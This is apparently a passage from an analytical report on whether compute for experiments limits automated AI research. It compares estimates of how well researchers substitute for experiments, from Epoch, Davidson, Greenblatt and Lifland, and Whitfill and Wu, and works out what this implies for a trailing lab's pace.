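Epoch also found that, of the software fields it looked at, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest algorithmic progress, both three- to fourfold a year. Lambert similarly argues that progress has followed compute too closely for him to believe that AI could keep accelerating by itself. The correlation suggests that experiments matter, but, as Epoch acknowledges, it can't show whether researchers could replace them. The number of researchers was also rising. OpenAI's staff, for instance, grew about 1.6-fold a year.

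Epoch also argues from history that earlier automation of research produced no explosion. Software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have all taken over work that researchers used to do, but they have had only modest effects on the pace of science. Epoch takes this as a sign that research tasks complement each other, though it accepts that this isn't direct evidence about researchers and experiments.

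Epoch's argument also dates from a time when coding tools could do much less, and Cunningham and colleagues report signs over the past year that AI is speeding up AI research. But a modest speed-up would fit Epoch's view, since an elasticity of 0.7 allows the leader more than a fivefold speed-up. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data on automation may not settle such disagreements, because people who expect different outcomes also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

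Lambert's evidence comes from how companies use their compute. He argues that compute is so scarce at the top laboratories that they are unlikely to let AI researchers spend billions of dollars' worth as they please, and that most of it goes to fairly predictable improvements in the next model. He also argues that if a little more research compute produced very rapid progress, companies would give serving customers a much lower priority, so he expects a falling share of compute for research to be a sign that no explosion is coming. This test is imperfect because companies also need revenue to pay for their chips.

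### When experiments are the only input

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a November 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, explores the limiting case in which researchers make no difference. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%.

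In this model, the horizon depends on the compute used to train a system and on the quality of the algorithms, which improves with experiment compute according to Jones's law. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's compute for research and development grew at roughly constant percentage rates. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the horizon's.

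They combined this with OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implied. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than on the existing trend. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

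The dates need updating because they are based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The model would fit this faster trend only if compute had been growing at more than twice its earlier rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested part of the model by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Their horizons rose with compute at a fairly steady rate, though they levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers do not consider this decisive because it covers only two families. The comparison also tests only how training compute affects a finished model, so it is not evidence that experiments alone drive research.

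An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model, using a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out human researchers, whose numbers grow far more slowly than compute, therefore makes little difference to the forecast. This result does not extend to automated researchers, because the paper assumes that runaway progress does not occur and says that the model would stop being accurate if it began.

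Whitfill does not claim that this assumption is likely to be true. In a research note (METR, 2026), he and Tom Cunningham list experiments among several possible bottlenecks and find the evidence for none of them overwhelming. They conclude that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

### What a follower would need

If ρ is well below zero, as in the lower rows of the earlier tables, extra chips speed up a follower's research far more than extra staff or a better model that only supplies more automated researchers. The compute-only model also gives a simple estimate of how far behind the follower would be, although the paper does not apply it to two rivals. Suppose the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both companies' compute grows at the same steady rate. The follower then repeats the leader's history with a delay, because its algorithms and final training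 runs are where the leader's were when the leader had a tenth of its present compute. If compute grows three- to fourfold a year, the delay is about two years. The follower would work at only 10% of the leader's pace if their algorithms were equally good, but it does not keep falling further behind, because its algorithms are less advanced and it has easier improvements left to find. In the long run, its percentage rate of progress matches the leader's.

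This estimate assumes that the follower copies nothing. Copying would shorten the delay, while a slowdown in the supply of chips would lengthen it. If the growth rate of compute halved for both companies, a tenfold gap would eventually mean a delay of about four years. If only the follower's compute grew more slowly, for example because of export controls, the delay would keep growing, and neither extra staff nor a stolen model would speed up its research.

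## The case that researchers can make up for missing experiments

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, agrees that AI research needs experiments but thinks that estimates from factories exaggerate the problem. He expects ρ for AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0 (an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1). Compared with Epoch's −0.4, a ρ of −0.2 raises the leader's ceiling more than fivefold, and a ρ of 0 removes it. Davidson calls the note rough, and he reached his range by argument, without new data.

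### Doubts about the factory estimates

Davidson argues that most estimates of ρ capture only short-run effects. For example, a factory that suddenly doubled its workforce would get little more done in the following year, because it would have too few machines. Over a decade, it could redesign its production to make better use of the extra people. Davidson relies on Jones (2003), which starts from a conflict between theory and data. Standard theory implies that an economy can grow steadily while computers get exponentially cheaper only if it has a Cobb-Douglas production function, but capital's share of income varies too much to fit such a function. Jones resolves this with a function whose elasticity of substitution is below 1 in the short run and exactly 1 in the long run.

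Davidson applies this to a company that suddenly acquires millions of automated researchers. The shortage of chips would hold them back at first. They would then reorganise the research to suit such a large workforce, and because they think quickly, this might take days or weeks instead of years.

This argument is weaker against Epoch's figure than against most others, because that figure already reflects years of adjustment, though not new technologies. Jones also offers a theoretical solution to a puzzle, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. The many reasons why substitution becomes easier with time do not explain why the elasticity should reach 1. Automated researchers might also need many experiments to find out which new ways of working succeed. The argument applies better to a follower before automation, because a company that has been short of chips for years has had time to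 develop methods that use fewer of them.

Davidson also objects to extrapolating so far from the estimates. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could raise the ratio of researchers to experiments by several orders of magnitude. A twofold change does little to distinguish between values of ρ. In the formula, doubling the leader's labour raises its research effort by 38% at ρ = −0.4, 40% at −0.2 and 41% at 0, while a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 4.9, 10 and 32. Studying how firms respond to wages, as Oberfield and Raval did, distinguishes the three values better, but it still covers only modest changes.

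However, this is a reason to trust every value of ρ less, including Davidson's. It also matters less before automation, when the follower has only ten times as many researchers per experiment as the leader, because that is a much smaller extrapolation than a thousandfold.

Another problem is that economic data record how many workers a firm has, but give little evidence of what would happen if those workers became cleverer or thought faster. Davidson expects both to matter a great deal in research. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, extra labour alone could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. If the guess is roughly right, either ρ is higher or skill has effects that the formula cannot represent as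 more labour.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate for AI companies has the same gap. Whitfill confirms in his forum comments (*All of Parker_Whitfill's Comments + Replies*) that it assumes all workers have the same skill and speed. This is the most useful of Davidson's doubts for a follower, which has a lot to gain from choosing its few experiments well.

### How low a ceiling is believable

These doubts weaken the case for a low ρ but do not give a range for it. To estimate one, Davidson asks how fast algorithms could improve if a company received trillions of superintelligent researchers today but no extra chips. The second column of the table shows Forethought's answers, derived from the CES formula. The third column, calculated for this report with the same formula, shows the speed-up from 900 times as much labour, the increase that Forethought's later work assumes for full automation.

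| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up | Speed-up with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 102 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | no limit | 30 |

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, which would rule out any ρ below about −0.3. He also doubts a ceiling below 30, which would rule out any ρ below −0.2. He bases these judgments on his own thinking and on discussions with AI researchers about what a company could do with so much labour. He thinks it would use less compute on each experiment and have much better ideas to test.

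Nobody has observed anything like this, so the judgement is based on intuition. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could argue that the ceiling is low. The conversion into ρ also depends on α, which he sets at 0.5. If α is two-thirds, which is closer to what companies' spending suggests, ceilings of 10 and 30 correspond to ρ of −0.18 and −0.12.

The follower's ceiling is a tenth of the leader's. If the leader's ceiling is 10, a follower with unlimited researchers could go as fast as the leader did with people alone, and if it is 30, the follower could go three times that fast.

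Davidson also mentions an extreme case that he thinks came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An infinite number of automated researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so carry out experiments without any chips set aside for that purpose. Labour can therefore replace experiments completely in principle, but doing so would leave a follower worse off in practice, because the automated researchers also run on chips and would use far more of them than the experiments would.

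#### One cheap route might be enough

Davidson's highest-ranked argument is that a company can improve AI systems in several ways and needs only one of them to be free of the limit. It might extrapolate from tiny experiments, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or use a model's own output to train its successor. If these routes have different values of ρ, a company with abundant labour will choose the one with the highest.

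The limit set by missing experiments might hold for a while and then disappear. Suppose the usual way of doing research has a ρ of −0.4, and an alternative has a ρ of 0 but is only a tenth as productive at today's mix of researchers and experiments. After a thousandfold increase in labour, the usual way gives the leader 4.9 times its old effort and the alternative gives 3.2 times. The alternative overtakes the usual way once the leader has about 2,600 times as many researchers per experiment as it has today, and from then on effort has no ceiling.

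In this example, the follower switches to the alternative at the same stage as the leader, because once both companies run their researchers on chips, they have the same ratio of researchers to experiments. The alternative would make both faster but leave the follower at about 10% of the leader's pace. It also has to keep producing improvements. If better scaffolding runs out of them after a tenfold gain, the company will be back to waiting for experiments.

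#### Davidson's forecast

Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defined it as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so his definition amounts to at least five years of progress at that rate in less than one year.

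Davidson's forecast is less optimistic than his criticisms of Epoch might suggest, and he is unsure whether he and Epoch disagree about the outcome. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, he expects the shortage of experiments to make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That is generous, because with only a thousandfold increase in labour, the leader's speed-up at −0.2 is already a third of what it is at 0. With a 100,000-fold increase, the speed-up is 20 at −0.2 and 316 at 0.

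### The first jump in speed

Forethought's later model, in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starts when AI systems take over all of a company's research. To estimate how much faster progress would be at that point, Davidson and Houlden assume, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, that there are 30 AI copies per human researcher, each 30 times as fast. But they assume each copy is only as skilled as the person it replaces.

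Davidson and Houlden compared several ways of estimating the speed-up. Surveys and interviews with AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. AI 2027's analysis of individual sources of speed-up gave 5 for an AI system that excels at coding, and 417 for one that matches the best human researchers in everything. Davidson and Houlden think the system that excels at coding is closer to the ones they have in mind.

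Their own calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function with α at 0.5. To allow for duplicated work, Davidson and Houlden raise the number of copies to the power 0.6. Faster thinking has no such penalty. The two changes multiply progress by

30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

They settled on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They set the median below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

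This range does little to narrow down the value of ρ. The same increase in labour gives a speed-up of 7.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 4.3 at −0.4, both well within the range. Even at −1, the speed-up is almost exactly 2. Unlike Epoch, Davidson and Houlden assume that the elasticity of substitution stays at 1 afterwards, so extra labour keeps speeding up research until the software approaches its physical limits. They call this an important assumption.

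Their distinction between numbers and speed favours a follower, which can run only a tenth as many copies as the leader but can run them just as fast. Its AI labour falls short only in the number of copies, and duplicated work makes extra copies less useful. Extending their calculation to two companies with equal human staff gives the follower 16% of the leader's pace if ρ is 0 and 12% if it is −0.2, compared with 10% when every copy counts in full.

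### A company with slower researchers

People find it hard to imagine what a thousand times as much labour would do, so Greenblatt suggests imagining what less labour would do. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, describes three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading developer, with 4,000 staff and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 staff, none better than NormalCorp's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 staff, all as good as the best human researchers, and 50 years.

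Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects only a small gain from automation has to explain why adding labour would speed up progress so much less than losing it would slow progress down.

The CES formula offers such an explanation. The table uses the formula, with α at 0.5, to compare the companies. It applies Greenblatt and Lifland's allowances for duplicated work but leaves out the differences in skill.

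| ρ | SlowCorp compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 times slower | 13 times faster |
| −0.4 | 37 times slower | 4.2 times faster |

Epoch's value therefore implies a large loss in one direction and a small gain in the other. Assuming that the two are equal is close to assuming that ρ is 0. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss the possibility that they are unequal, using a farm as an example. A hundredth of the water would ruin the wheat, but a hundred times as much would hardly increase the harvest, because the farm would run short of land.

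They doubt that AI research is like this, because it would mean that human researchers happen to be about as fast and as numerous as is useful. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly could use the same reasoning to conclude that faster researchers would not help their companies. The aliens would be wrong, since human companies have faster researchers and make faster progress. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that today's mix of researchers and chips is special, but it does not prove them wrong. The mix might be special because companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, and they would stop adding either one when it became much less useful than the other.

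Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that SlowCorp would be slow partly because today's methods suit today's ratio of staff to compute. A company that had always had very little labour would have developed other methods and would not be as far behind as the comparison suggests. If SlowCorp's true loss is smaller, the gain inferred for AutomatedCorp should be smaller too.

### What past growth in compute shows

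Greenblatt also objects to a low ρ on historical grounds. He estimates that compute for AI experiments has grown about 100 million-fold since 2012, the year of AlexNet, the image-recognition neural network that started the present boom. The number of people doing frontier research has grown perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the two inputs were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit in that time.

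Suppose that staff and compute matter equally today, and that each researcher had a ten-thousandth as much compute in 2012. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more compute in 2012 would have raised research effort by 0.98%, and 1% more staff by only 0.02%, so hiring would have been almost pointless. If staff and compute had instead mattered equally in 2012, extra compute would add almost nothing now, and companies would not be spending billions of dollars on it. At ρ = −0.2, 1% more staff in 2012 would have raised research effort by 0.14%, which is easier to believe.

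Davidson found this objection compelling and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2, provided that the formula measures experiments in raw compute. He thought it much weaker if the formula should count near-frontier experiments instead. Developers have scaled up their largest training runs at least as fast as their total compute, so the number of such experiments has probably stayed level or fallen a little. He guessed that research labour, after allowing for duplication and a decline in average quality, had grown only about tenfold. If the two inputs were in balance at the start, 1% more staff would still raise research effort by 0.28% at ρ = −0.4. Experiments would have become scarcer without becoming a hard limit, which Davidson considered roughly realistic.

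The slow aliens are also a problem for this version. If near-frontier experiments and labour were strong complements, aliens with very little labour would have no use for more compute. Davidson thought they would still benefit from it, because they could run every experiment at full size or have a program search through many designs automatically. He considered this the best argument against a low ρ for near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

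Another participant in the exchange replied that Greenblatt had left out prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two were fairly strong complements. If compute became 100 times cheaper relative to staff, a company with an elasticity of 0.7 would increase its compute per researcher 25-fold, and one with an elasticity of 1 would increase it 100-fold. Estimating the elasticity therefore requires comparing the change in compute per researcher with the change in relative prices.

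This correction is fair, but it doesn't answer another of Greenblatt's points. In the example, the company with an elasticity of 0.7 buys 25 times as much compute per researcher when the price falls to a hundredth, so its spending on compute relative to staff falls to a quarter of what it was. AI companies have not cut their relative spending on compute in this way as chips got cheaper. Davidson's explanation is again that near-frontier experiments keep growing, so a company has to spend more and more to run the same number of them. Which side the history supports therefore depends heavily on what counts as an experiment.

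Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and there may be a limit to how quickly a company can run them one after another. Davidson expects this to slow research somewhat, but doubts that it would prevent a tenfold speed-up. Extra chips would do little to speed up such a sequence, so the limit would affect the leader at least as much as the follower, and much of the leader's advantage in chips would be wasted.

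### What a follower could recover

If ρ is in Davidson's range, a follower can make up for much of its shortage of chips while people still do most of the research. The next table, again calculated from the formula with α at 0.5, shows the follower's effort relative to a leader with ten times as many chips. The middle column is for a follower with ten times as much effective labour as the leader, perhaps because its staff are more skilled or have a better model to assist them. The last column shows what the follower would gain from additional experiments once automation has raised the leader's labour a thousandfold and the follower's a hundredfold.

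| ρ | Equal labour | Ten times the leader's labour | Gain from 1% more experiments after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 100% | 0.50% |
| −0.1 | 30% | 77% | 0.67% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 60% | 0.80% |
| −0.4 | 24% | 39% | 0.94% |

At ρ = 0, the extra labour makes up for the missing chips completely. At ρ = −0.2, it raises the follower from 28% of the leader's pace to 60%, but at Epoch's −0.4 it raises the follower only to 39%. Better models and staff therefore help a follower much more if Davidson is right, though they close the gap only if the leader lacks them.

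Labour can help a follower less once research is automated. Suppose the follower then develops automated researchers that do ten times as much work per chip as the leader's. This would raise the follower from 10% of the leader's pace to 32% if ρ = 0, but only to 15% if ρ = −0.2. A government that wanted to preserve the leader's advantage would have good reason to guard the leader's models and best staff if ρ were 0, but its control over chips would matter much more if ρ were −0.2.

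The last column also shows that, if Davidson is right, the limit on experiments is weaker but still exists. For values of ρ below the very top of his range, the automated follower is still shorter of experiments than of researchers, and the imbalance grows as labour increases. At ρ = −0.2, another hundredfold increase in labour would raise the benefit of 1% more experiments from four times to ten times that of 1% more researchers.

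## The estimate from four laboratories' hiring and computing

Most of the evidence on σ so far comes from factories, national statistics and intuition. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it in the companies that build frontier models, using data on how much staff and computing hardware OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024 and what they paid for each. They got two contradictory estimates, depending on how they measured the experiment input. σ is 2.58 when the input is total experiment compute, which would make researchers good substitutes for experiments. When the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10, effectively zero, and extra researchers would be useless to a developer that is short of experiments.

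### Inferring substitution from prices

Over that decade, the price of a given amount of calculation fell steeply compared with wages. A company should respond by using far more compute per employee if it can easily replace researchers with experiments, but if it needs the two in fixed proportions, it should keep compute per employee the same and save the money. The strength of the response therefore gives σ. Oberfield and Raval applied the same reasoning to factories but compared places with high and low wages, while Whitfill and Wu compare each company with itself in other years.

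To turn this into an equation, suppose a company wants to achieve a given research effort R as cheaply as possible. Let H be its staff, E its experiment compute, w the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the company could move a dollar from one to the other and get more research for the same money. In symbols,

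(∂R/∂H) / w = (∂R/∂E) / r

where ∂R/∂H is the effort that one more employee adds, and ∂R/∂E the effort that one more unit of compute adds. In the CES formula, ∂R/∂H divided by ∂R/∂E is ((1 − α)/α) · (E/H)^(1/σ), which at the cheapest mix must equal w/r. Solving for E/H and taking logarithms gives

ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(α/(1 − α))

The last term is a constant, so a plot of ln(E/H) against ln(w/r) should be a straight line with slope σ. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a company would use 10 times as much compute per employee when σ is 1, and about 380 times as much when σ is 2.58.

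This method avoids having to measure how much progress each company made, but it assumes that companies minimised their costs at market prices and that AI systems did none of the research before 2025. Whitfill and Wu think the second assumption is safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

### Two definitions of an experiment

The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. But a trial run that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about the much larger models of 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeat the estimate with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they write as x·E/T. T is the compute that the company uses to train its models, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The same derivation then gives

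ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

As long as x doesn't change over time, it is part of the constant and has no effect on σ.

An invented example shows why the two versions disagree. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay level, and a company doubles its staff and uses 16 times as much compute, both for training and for experiments. Its raw compute per employee has risen eightfold in response to a halving of the price, so σ is 3 (because 2³ = 8). But each near-frontier experiment now needs 16 times the compute and so costs eight times as much. The company runs the same number of these experiments with twice the staff, so experiments per employee have halved in response to an eightfold rise in price, which makes σ one-third.

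In both versions, the company's budget has shifted towards compute. The shift suggests that the company was replacing researchers with compute if compute got cheaper, but that it could not do without experiments if they got more expensive.

#### The results and their margins of error

The table gives Whitfill and Wu's main estimates and the checks in their appendix, with standard errors in brackets. The left one is the conventional standard error, which allows a company's errors to be correlated across years. The right one comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that also adds random noise to each variable, with more noise where they were less sure of the data. They give only the conventional standard error for the check in the last row.

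| Data used | Firm-years | σ, total experiment compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
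| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the near-frontier estimate of −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero. With the Monte Carlo errors, the 95% range is about −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments and 1.3 to 3.9 for total compute. The near-frontier result is barely compatible with Epoch's figure of 0.7 from manufacturing, which is at the top of the range. These ranges may be too narrow, because errors calculated this way tend to be too small when the data cover only four firms.

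The last row uses an instrument because some influences affect both wages and compute use. For example, if researchers became better at using chips, a company might pay them more and give them more chips, and in the regression, this would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the relative price that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. The results hardly changed. But local wages predict the relative price much less well once the regression also includes training compute. The usual measure of their predictive strength falls from 125 to 9.9, just under the conventional minimum of 10.

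Adjusting compute prices brings σ for total compute below 1, contrary to Whitfill and Wu's statement that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. The adjustment seems to come from a discussion of an earlier version that they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader argued that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the price of compute had effectively fallen much faster than the rental price of chips. The same growth in compute per employee would then be a weaker response to a larger change in price. Whitfill and Wu agreed and obtained 0.89 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months.

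However, the equation they gave for this on the forum looks incomplete. Better algorithms lower the price of an experiment, but they also let the company run more experiments on each chip. Efficiency therefore belongs on both sides of the equation, and they added it only to the price. When σ is 1, a company spends a fixed share of its budget on compute, so better algorithms should not change how many chips it rents per employee. The adjusted equation implies that they would. Adding efficiency to both sides raises the estimate to roughly 1.5, if all the variables follow steady trends. (This calculation is not Whitfill and Wu's.) The reader's point is a good reason to think 2.58 is too high, but the corrected estimate probably still indicates substitutes rather than complements.

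### The missing data on experiments

The most serious weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on experiment compute. They took each company's training compute from Epoch's database and divided it by three, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, and they call it the coarsest of their variables.

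As a result, the estimate for total compute measures how training compute per employee changed as chips got cheaper. But companies also trained larger models because larger models were better and investors would pay for them. The regression treats all of the growth in compute per employee as a response to prices, so it could produce a high estimate of σ even if compute had replaced no researchers.

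The assumption does more damage to the near-frontier estimate. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is always x/3, for a small company in 2016 and a large one in 2024 alike. Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. Putting E = T/3 into their equation shows the problem:

ln T − ln H − ln 3 = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

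Training compute is now on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on whether staff numbers varied with relative prices among firm-years with similar training compute. If staff numbers did not vary with prices in this way, the estimate is zero, whatever the true value of σ. Random errors in the relative prices would also tend to bias the estimate towards zero.

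A σ of zero also conflicts with the companies' hiring. If researchers could not replace near-frontier experiments, and the number of those experiments never changed, a cost-minimising company would never hire anyone. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report, from Whitfill and Wu's data, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's headcounts grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. Either the number of near-frontier experiments also grew, or extra researchers were useful without extra experiments. The regression can still return zero because it estimates the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln T separately, although the model requires them to add up to 1.

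In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu said they would prefer the near-frontier estimate if they had to choose. They reasoned that if total compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but it did. They conceded that this reasoning was far from conclusive, and their paper no longer states a preference. The test is weaker still because their figure for experiments is training compute divided by three. Holding training compute constant in the regression therefore holds experiment compute constant too, so σ would probably change even if total compute were the right measure.

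The ratio of one-third may also be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. σ would not be affected if the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

#### Staff, wages and chip prices

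The other variables are better but still involve a lot of guesswork. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a company that sells business data, and include product and office staff as well as researchers. This doesn't distort the estimate if researchers stayed a constant share of the total. If companies hired mainly product and sales staff after ChatGPT became popular, the data understate how fast compute per researcher grew.

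For wages, Whitfill and Wu had DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, when it was still a non-profit. They filled in the rest from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites, and assumed that salaries make up 40% of total pay. The price of compute is what each company's cloud provider charged to rent chips, adjusted for the chips' speed, with some guesswork about which chips each company used. Anthropic contributes only three years of data and DeepSeek two, so most of the evidence comes from DeepMind and OpenAI. (The years listed in the paper add up to 25, although the regressions use 27.)

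Readers on the forum also doubted the data. One calculated that the method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that understating compute by a constant factor would not change σ, as long as the error was unrelated to relative prices, but he agreed that the gap should make people less confident in the estimates.

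Another reader doubted that the companies minimise costs as the method requires. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5 and doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18, yet the company spent more on chips. By his figures, spending was out of proportion to usefulness by a factor of nine. The reply cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If Anthropic's spending was similar, the factor falls to about 3.6, which is still large.

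The reader suggested several explanations. Companies pay staff largely in shares whose value has soared, and they get some of their chips through partnerships, perhaps not at market prices. Fast-growing companies may also be limited by how quickly they can train and manage new staff. The reply accepted that such costs could bias σ if they changed over time, and that σ itself might not be constant. These objections apply to both versions of the estimate, and more accurate figures for experiment compute would not resolve them.

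### An earlier estimate from computer vision

Researchers don't need to infer usefulness from spending if they can observe the results directly. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, did this for image recognition, where papers report each new model's accuracy. They used 136 results from 2012 to 2021 on two standard tests, one for classifying images and one for finding objects in them. They measured progress by how much a model improved on the baseline models other researchers were using at the time.

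The inputs were the compute used to train the model and the skill of the team. To measure skill, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict a paper's citations and the prestige of its journal from its authors' track records. In the combined data, 1% more compute went with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more skill with 0.28–0.30%. Across all their models, the estimates imply a compute share of 29–44%. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a follower with equal staff and a tenth of the compute would work at 36–51% of the leader's pace, compared with 22% if the share is two-thirds.

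The study started from a Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is 1, and tested whether the data fitted that value. The estimates clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. This seems to support the top of Davidson's range, but the test uses an approximation to the CES formula that is accurate only near σ = 1, so it would be a poor guide if the true value were far away. The estimate of σ also depends on the unit used to measure skill, and skill has no natural unit. The compute figures cover only the model that each paper presents, not the experiments that led to it. So the study measures how skill and training compute combine in a published result, in a field where models were small by today's standards.

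### Two estimates, two opposite followers

Whitfill and Wu's estimates have opposite implications in the example of two rivals with equal staff. The table uses the CES formula with α at 0.5 and also includes their figure with adjusted prices. The two right-hand columns show the factor by which the follower's effort would increase after automation if it had as many researchers, or as many experiments, as the leader.

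| σ | Follower's pace before automation | Follower's pace after automation | Researchers at the leader's level | Experiments at the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (total compute) | 46% | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.89 (adjusted prices) | 29% | 10% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 10 |

If σ is 2.58, a follower should put almost all its resources into getting more or better automated researchers. If σ is zero, automated researchers would not speed up either company, and only more experiments would help the follower.

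The last row assumes that both companies need experiments of the same size. If the follower's largest training run is also a tenth of the leader's, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as the leader, each a tenth of the size. With equal staff, the formula then gives it the same research effort as the leader, though its discoveries might work only for smaller models. The estimate of zero is therefore compatible with a follower moving at either 10% or 100% of the leader's pace.

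Cunningham and colleagues' paper, whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's findings "inconclusive". It gives as reasons the quality of the data and the unsettled question of whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by other researchers, cites Whitfill and Wu's work for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour, but leaves experiment compute out of its own model.

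### Assigning compute at random

Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the algorithms. Random assignment would keep the comparison from depending on wages, investors' enthusiasm or the company's view of who deserves more chips. Whitfill and Wu also say they plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

Such a trial would have to vary the budgets a lot. With α at 0.5, a team with a hundredth of the usual compute would achieve 35% of the usual research effort if σ is 2.58, 10% if σ is 1 and 4% if σ is 0.7. These results are much easier to tell apart than those for a team with a tenth of the compute, which are the same as the figures for the follower's pace before automation. The trial would also have to run long enough for differences in luck to average out. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to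 settle the matter, partly because checking whether a discovery works at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute at random, which would measure substitution more directly than varying compute alone. Because this is expensive, they also suggest using AI agents instead of people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ, so the answers would be more useful for estimating α.

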